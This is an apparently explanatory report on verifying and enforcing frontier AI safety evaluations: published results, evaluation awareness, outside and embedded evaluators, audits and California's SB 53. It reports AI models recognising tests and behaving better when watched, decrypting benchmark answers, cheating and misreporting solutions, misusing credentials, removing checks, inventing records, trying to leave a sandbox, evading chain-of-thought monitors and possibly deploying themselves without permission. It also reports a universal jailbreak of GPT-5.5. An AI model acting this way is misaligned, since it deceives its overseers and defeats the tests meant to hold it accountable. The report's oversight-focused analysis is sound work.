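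Reed and colleagues want developers to publish, before testing, examples of results that would lead them to assign a higher risk level. These examples need not bind the developer, because tests can conflict and there may be good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of relying on one score. Publishing them would still let readers see whether the developer had changed its standard. For instance, it would have shown whether OpenAI chose its threshold for Astra's protein test before it knew the score.

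### Tests with and without safeguards

A model may contain the information needed to make a chemical weapon but refuse to provide it. Evaluators can switch off the safeguards to test for that information, or leave them on to test whether the model or the programs around it block dangerous requests.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported safety tests either with safeguards or without them, but not both. OpenAI had published both for o1. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests, but had not reported how well the finished models' safeguards worked. Google had reported only tests with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

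To show why both tests matter, they measured how four models answered questions about weapons-related chemistry that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
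| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 would look as dangerous as GPT-4o from the first column alone, and as safe as Gemini from the second alone. But someone who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would have a more knowledgeable model than Gemini. Bowen and colleagues used thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they admit are arbitrary. They could not get versions of the models without safeguards, so the harmless questions are only a substitute for a proper test of what the models know. All four models are now old, but newer ones can also differ in both knowledge and compliance.

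In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), the same researchers propose requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and a less detailed report to the public. A developer could then tell those bodies exactly how capable its unprotected model is without also telling people who might want to steal it.

### When the claim is that safeguards hold

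Until mid-2025, leading developers mostly argued that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous biological capabilities. Within a few months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have such capabilities, and were relying on safeguards to prevent misuse. By November 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical for hacking and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the first model rated High for AI self-improvement that OpenAI had released to customers. Any one of these ratings is inconsistent with claiming that the model is too weak to do harm.

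Outsiders can refute a claim that a model lacks a capability by getting the released model to do the task, and one clear success is enough. They can also attack a product's safeguards, but finding a way through doesn't tell them everything they need to know, because the developer may quickly block that attack and argue that the safeguards now hold.

A company also protects a model with several measures at once. Classifiers block harmful answers, staff review suspicious accounts, and security teams guard the weights. Outsiders cannot legally test how well a company would resist theft of the weights. They also cannot easily tell whether a classifier used in the published test is running for every customer today. Developers have good reason to withhold many details that would help readers judge these measures.

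Another weakness of published refusal rates is that they are averages over the requests testers chose to write, whereas attackers look for the requests that work. In independent tests, the security company Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

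Some of these safeguards also depend on the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing that result, but readers cannot tell from it how much misconduct the monitors would now miss.

### Who can repeat the test

Readers can seldom rerun the most sensitive tests, which would be the ideal way to check a doubtful result. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons and published none of them. Reed and colleagues note that readers could not tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts. One example question, with the pathogen's name removed, would have shown this without revealing much.

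Evidence from real use is even harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about how models behave often comes from private conversations, which normally only the model's developer can study. Users have good reason to want them kept private.

Models can find the answers to public test questions. When Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online, the model in some cases recognised which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also warns that the answers to many public tests leak into papers and blog posts, where a model can find them by searching. A developer can protect a test by keeping the questions secret, but readers then have to trust the developer.

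If readers cannot repeat a test, they need to know who ran it and under what conditions. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside testers, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for the testers' access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. Average scores for Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so readers could not count on the same detail even from one company. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a team could score well by fully describing poor work.

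*From Claims to Compliance*, a study by Mahule presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, assessed 412 individual claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford. It found 38.1% of the claims well supported. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% had no support. Many cards on Hugging Face describe small or free models with no safety team behind them, so these percentages cannot be applied to the system cards of frontier developers.

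### Models that recognise a test

Relying on a published evaluation means assuming that the model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested could make results unreliable, both in tests of what it can do and in tests of how it tends to behave. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability in the first kind or behave unusually well in the second.

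Several recent models show signs of behaving differently when they recognize a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers found patterns inside the model linked to noticing fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, and cites Redwood Research's work on Sonnet 4.5 and its own experience with o3.

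In a small experiment in November 2026, peralice gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable model a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

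Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the author's other traps, which at first looked like unusual honesty. On closer inspection, it had made false claims about some of its solutions and exploited weaknesses in an ordinary programming test not designed as a trap. The author spent a couple of days on the work, measured the effect of the added line on only one task, and calls the findings very tentative.

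In OpenAI's own study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' results on a safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a task. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Mentions of being tested appeared in their output in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

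Success depended most on what the models guessed the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions planted in their materials, presumably because ignoring a warning would be the right response if it were a trick.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating its correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and stating a wrong one lowered it. This may help explain Fable 5.2's reaction, since the added line mentioned both a benchmark and what it measured. However, the test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample.

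OpenAI drew on the study in December 2026. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness can make a developer overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. Infobae reports that OpenAI finds each generation of models better at spotting the signs of a test, such as artificial data or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a reaction. A model may therefore recognize a test that its predecessor took to be realistic. This makes comparing the two models' scores on that test less informative, although such comparisons fill much of a typical system card.

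Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

Readers cannot correct a published score for this effect unless they know its direction and size. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of test runs and recognises the test in half of all runs. Its misbehaviour rate in the runs where it does not recognise the test could be anywhere from zero, if all the misbehaviour occurs in the other runs, to 4%, if none of it does.

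In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that awareness of being tested seemed to influence a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

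### Attempts at more realistic tests

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by replaying real work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which researchers take recent conversations, remove details that identify the users, and study what a new model would do in the same situations. The company's test of Astra on past coding sessions was a simulation of this kind. Models are less likely to recognise such simulations as tests, but they still can if the simulated responses from software tools are inconsistent.

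Developers can also build evaluations from past incidents. OpenAI paused the internal use of a new model built for long tasks after several incidents in 2026, and turned the failures into tests. It found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is better evidence than a high score alone, because it connects the test to the behavior it is supposed to predict. But the company made both measurements itself, and tests based on past incidents may miss new kinds of failure.

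OpenAI also gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for a model's flaws. In these audits, according to Infobae, models used other people's login details, removed checks that blocked their progress, invented records, and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. An audit can prove that a model is capable of such conduct, but it is a poor guide to how often the conduct occurs in ordinary use, because the agents are looking for the worst cases.

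### What a weak report is still good for

Defenders of publication can accept most of these criticisms. Even a poor report commits the developer to a claim that someone may later prove false. Meta reported which hacking tests it ran and how its model scored, so other researchers did not need Meta's files or an employee's help to show that the tests were inadequate.

Critics can also work from what a developer publishes about its methods. Reed and colleagues could compare Gemini with human experts because Google had named the tests it used. Because OpenAI had disclosed the format of its test, they could also show that a change of format hid o3's progress. cheema could ask what Anthropic's 43% meant only because the company had published the number and described the calculation.

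A published evaluation also lets readers check a developer's wording against its evidence. OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* points out that the system card showed only that Astra had scored higher on an evaluation, and argues that OpenAI should say "better on the evals" if that is what the company means. Without the card, readers could have compared the claim only with their own impressions of the model.

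Even a company with a stake in the results can audit a public test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming test, are broken. OpenAI notes that such flaws can give a false picture of a model's capabilities and distort the case for its safety. All developers that had relied on the test could then reconsider their results.

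This defence works only when a claim is specific enough to be proved false. Meta wrote of Llama 3.1 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". The statement describes what Meta noticed and does not define "meaningful". If someone later used the model to help make a weapon, Meta could still say the statement was true when written. Google DeepMind's score of 0.15, by contrast, was for a particular test and number of attempts, and readers could see how much the result changed when Google recalculated it.

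Detailed reports also open companies to more criticism than vague ones do. If Anthropic had never measured evaluation awareness, cheema could not have faulted its explanation of the measurement. A common checklist such as STREAM reduces the incentive to be vague, because readers can criticise a company for leaving out items on the list.

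## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Outside testers can learn more than readers of a system card, who see only what the developer decided to include. Some attack the model themselves, and a few have worked in a developer's offices and read its internal data. If these testers can find out whether a company tested properly without waiting for it to publish, the premise that outsiders can observe testing only through publication is false.

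Developers still control most of the access that outside evaluators have. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) notes that the companies hold the data, logs and models evaluators need. The companies therefore largely decide what outsiders assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what becomes public. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations behind them and found that 68% were the developers' own. The same few outside testers appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

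### Four arrangements

Outside testers range from a researcher with an ordinary customer account to an auditor who can ask for any record.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | Who chooses the tests | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model without the company's help | The product that customers use | The tester | The tester | Nobody, because the model is already out |
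| Pre-release access | An unreleased version, usually over a remote connection | The tester, within limits set by the developer | The tester, often only with the developer's approval | The developer |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Internal systems, staff and documents | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | In the strongest version, the evaluator, after redactions | The developer |
| Full audit of the company's practices | Any record needed to compare its conduct with a standard | The auditor, following the standard | Whoever the contract or law allows | The developer, unless a law gives a regulator the power |

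Testers who work on a released model depend least on the developer. METR evaluated models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family in 2025, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the resulting reports as having had "no company involvement". *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves the term "third-party" for testers this independent and calls testers under contract to the developer "second-party". It argues that third-party testing draws on far more people, avoids conflicts of interest and responds faster to new problems.

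Outside evaluators may face legal risks if a company's terms of service forbid their work. At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers called for legal protections for them, known as "safe harbors", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

Outside evaluators also cannot test a company's unreleased models unless it gives them access. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) measures public models on skills useful for AI research. Two weeks earlier, another METR team with access to Anthropic's unreleased models had reported that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that, apart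 from one jump, the pace had not changed.

A test of the product also cannot show whether the developer kept a promise to test. If the imagined companies Alder and Birch released equally safe models, an outside tester would get the same result from both and could not tell that Birch had skipped its own evaluation.

Pre-release access lets testers find dangers before the public is exposed to them. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published their first joint pre-release evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they tested its skills in biology, hacking and software, and obtained answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The American institute had access under a voluntary agreement. A developer can refuse access, as Anthropic reportedly did to AISI over Claude Mythos 5.1.

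Developers' safety frameworks leave them room to refuse outside evaluations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as using these evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI as using them "when available and feasible". Under such wording, a company could go years without an outside test and never clearly break its promise.

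Testers may also receive an unfinished version. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. The Center warned that it could not judge the model reliably without experimenting on the final version and having its own staff train the model further. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats that warning and calls the early exercises informal pilots.

Companies have also influenced the resulting reports. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 left out some extracts from the model's reasoning, details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR said the cuts did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. He thought it reasonable for a company to review a report that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

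### GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after AISI had tested its hacking ability and the safeguards meant to stop criminals from using that ability. AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

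Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model similar in ability to GPT-5.5, from the general public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and relied on its safeguards. The model was supposed to refuse dangerous hacking requests unless they came from people OpenAI had vetted.

AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for a whole class of forbidden requests. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. AISI could not verify the fix because it was unable to test the final version properly.

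Blocking every known attack is limited evidence of security, because an attacker needs only one that nobody has found yet. To check the repair, AISI would have had to search for new attacks on the final version, and for longer than before. Suppose that the repair had achieved nothing, that a team like AISI's would still find a new way in every six hours on average, and that it was equally likely to succeed at any moment. The team would find nothing in a six-hour retest about 37% of the time (e^−1 ≈ 0.37). It would have to search for 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5%. The six-hour average comes from a single observation, so the real average could be quite different, but a quick retest would have revealed little about whether the repair worked.

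Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's new safeguards worked, and that a company has no obligation to listen to the testers it lets in. Transformer does not claim that the model was dangerous. The safeguards may have worked, and OpenAI also monitored requests and banned suspicious users.

AISI observed a failure directly, without relying on a system card, but it had no power to delay the launch while the repair remained unverified. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects to the default that companies may proceed unless an outsider can show that a particular system is dangerous. It would put the burden of proof on the developer, and quotes AISI's statement that its evaluations are "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". Defenders of outside testing could accept this objection and still want the tests, since someone would have to check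 the developer's proof of safety.

### Whether companies act on the findings

GPT-5.5 is one case, and OpenAI at least announced a repair. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for such responses across the industry. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

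The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. The researchers judged that 179 of those met the criteria for significant risk they had set in advance. They then searched for a specific and proportionate response to each one, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. To count, a response had to be public, and the company had to attribute it explicitly to the finding.

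The researchers found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies failed to act, because a company might fix a flaw quietly or announce the fix without crediting the tester. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have addressed 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. The Belfer Center presents its result as a lack of public evidence that companies respond consistently, and the data support no stronger claim. Casper also co-wrote the paper by Charnock and colleagues in favour of embedded evaluators, so he is not neutral about the remedy.

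Even on the most charitable reading, the study undercuts the idea that publication is enough for enforcement, because every finding in the sample was already public. The Belfer Center proposes a remedy from industries such as food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for getting access, demanding a response and checking the fix.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

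A developer can cause harm with a model before selling it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, and tests timed to product launches can easily miss this. METR tried to cover the period before launch with a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

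METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected that to change within months.

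No company had the right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR is frank about the concessions it made in return:

- A company could leave the pilot at any time, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the release of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
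- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

A company's ability to withdraw without public notice matters most when interpreting the list of participants. Four companies appear in the report, but nobody outside METR could tell from it whether a fifth had joined, disliked the early findings and left. Readers could infer a withdrawal from a company's absence only if METR had announced the participants at the start.

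METR says that it stands by its conclusions and that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It accepts no payment for these assessments, although developers give it free access to their models. A company still has leverage over METR, because METR cannot do this work without an invitation.

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee who worked on the report describes how the companies supplied information. Every question needed an obvious link to the risk of misbehaving AI, so METR could not make open requests such as asking for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without its blueprints, by asking whether the owners are "aware of any doors that might be unlocked".

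### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a company can test its safeguards directly. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. The six-day inquiry by METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI that summer was more limited. Charnock and colleagues explain that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

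Both visits were short. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators continuously, with access similar to an employee's. Altman then promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Anthropic has since published most of its terms. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the firm that will evaluate it, and that the company says pooled or government funding would be better.

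The arrangement with METR goes further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them have company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They have no access to customers' data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It also reports that the six are not allowed to share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

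Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval before they publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's account of biological and chemical risks, is in that tier. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

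Anthropic compares the scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested how much of what evaluators learn through this deep access reaches the public. From August to October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The project began before the new scheme and was separate from it. The team saw results from unreleased models and interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

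Under this older agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions at the top and includes a table describing the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

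Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. The October terms may not have kept much of this evidence from being cut, since Anthropic gives training and computing power as examples of information too sensitive to publish.

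METR could still contradict Anthropic in public. In May, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). In November, it reviewed a later report using private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

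METR compared Anthropic's results with its published rule, as outsiders try to do from a system card, but METR could also see unpublished results. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review in a comment quoted by thezvi, writing that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. The training delay at the end of November can't be credited to METR, since Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it.

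Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to publish detailed reports at least once a quarter and to say when a redaction affects their conclusions. They also want the developer to announce which recommendations it will follow. If the developer ignores a serious concern, the evaluator would take it to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body. Without recourse to a government body, an evaluator who finds a serious problem cannot report it to anyone with the power to overrule the company.

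### A full audit

An embedded evaluator may spend months on one system, such as the one that monitors agents. An auditor compares a company's overall practices with a standard, and would check whether it ran every promised test, kept honest records, restricted access to model weights and followed its own rules when deciding to launch. Auditing is the most useful of the four arrangements for checking a promise about testing. An auditor could find a gap in Birch's records and ask to see the missing test, and could catch Cedar by comparing the score in its system card with the score in its logs.

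*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge developers' claims, and that they scrutinize AI less rigorously than consumer products, corporate accounts or food. The external evaluator in the White House Accord would check only a company's internal controls. Illinois goes further and requires an annual audit by law.

Auditors need a standard that is hard to meet with documents alone. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. A company with a clean audit certificate may find it easier to deflect complaints, even if the auditor reviewed only its paperwork.

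### Testing in confidence

Governments can collect test results without publishing any. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for the tests by early August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to release the results or say whether a company had taken part. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and found the process "productive".

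The public therefore knows that the government reviewed Astra, but not what would have counted as failing. A Cato Institute commentary calls this a black box. It argues that outsiders cannot judge whether the evaluators are competent, and may suspect that political connections decided which companies won approval. The commentary accepts that the government should withhold details that would help someone plan a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one.

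The European Union's arrangement is also partly confidential. Developers that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on the risks of their most advanced models and what they have done about them. The public may see only a summary. The Code also requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators for these models, subject to conditions it sets out. The Code itself is public, so anyone can learn what a company must report, whereas the American framework keeps both the questions and the answers secret.

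Confidential reporting lets a regulator read a full account of how testers defeated a safeguard and order a repair, without giving criminals the same information. It also protects trade secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes the tension between the access that evaluators need and a company's interest in keeping its system private. One person familiar with the companies' dealings told Reuters that the information they guard most closely can also be relevant to a model's risks. If everything an evaluator saw became public, companies would show evaluators less.

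Third, a confidential channel may produce franker answers, provided that the company trusts the regulator to keep them private. Staff may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to appear in a newspaper or in court. METR's experience with its questionnaire supports this, since its questions went through lawyers and communications staff and it received what the Planned Obsolescence post calls "a Very Official Response".

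If a regulator keeps its evaluations secret, the public must trust the regulator as well as the company. Even a regulator that judged a model correctly could not prove it. Secrecy about dangerous methods is easy to justify, but a regulator could safely publish most of what citizens need to judge its work: the standard it applies, the names of the companies it tests, and whether each model passed.

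Governments have acted without publishing evaluations. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, citing national security, and Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to the government picking the customers.

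These interventions were far more forceful than anything METR or AISI could have done, but neither intervention enforced a promise about testing. The order to Anthropic was based on export controls, and OpenAI complied with a request. If officials had found that a company had lied about a safety test, the public could not have distinguished that from a dispute over foreign customers.

### What these checks need from publication

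Suppose that Birch, which skipped its promised test, now has an embedded evaluator. When the evaluator asks for the results and learns there are none, an outsider has observed the breach before Birch publishes anything. In this respect, outside evaluation replaces publication by the developer, and the premise fails.

The response to the breach depends on who employs the evaluator. A government inspector with legal powers could act on it without publishing anything. An evaluator from a nonprofit can tell Birch's board or its managers, who may have skipped the test themselves. If they do nothing, the evaluator can only apply pressure by telling regulators, customers or the public. That pressure depends on the evaluator's right to publish its own findings, which matters more here than whether Birch publishes a system card.

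Most outside evaluators of frontier AI are in the second position, and some still need the company's approval to publish. They would gain a good deal from a right to disclose four facts: that a review took place, what access the company refused, whether the evaluator agrees with the company's conclusion, and whether redactions removed evidence that mattered. Disclosing these facts would not help an attacker or reveal a training method. METR's November reports disclosed all four about Anthropic, even after the company had removed most of the best evidence, so readers could at least see where METR disagreed and how much they had to take on trust.

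## When the law can hold a developer to its word

METR can publish its disagreement with a developer, but it cannot fine the company or order it to change. A state attorney general can ask a court to do both. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI statutes that turn some of a developer's promises into legal duties. Older state laws against deceptive or dangerous business conduct also apply to AI companies.

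### What California's SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI laws. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the section on penalties covers only large ones.

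The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
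- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Many voluntary promises fall outside this definition. For instance, a company that broke its White House commitment to do research on bias would not violate SB 53.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from its own internal use of models. The law itself doesn't set thresholds or specify tests.

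The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

The voluntary commitments had no such deadline. Under SB 53, a delay like the 22 days Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a violation, provided the model had used enough computing power for the law to cover it. Calling the release "experimental" might not excuse the delay, because the law exempts a release only if its main purpose is to let others develop or evaluate the model, and Google had opened this one to the public.

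Developers may redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years, neither of which the Seoul commitments required.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The imagined company Cedar, which replaced an alarming result with a reassuring one, could not use that defence. Birch would also violate the law if it had promised in its framework to run the test it skipped, even if it published nothing about the result.

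### Incidents, insiders and penalties

SB 53 requires developers to give the state some information in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents.

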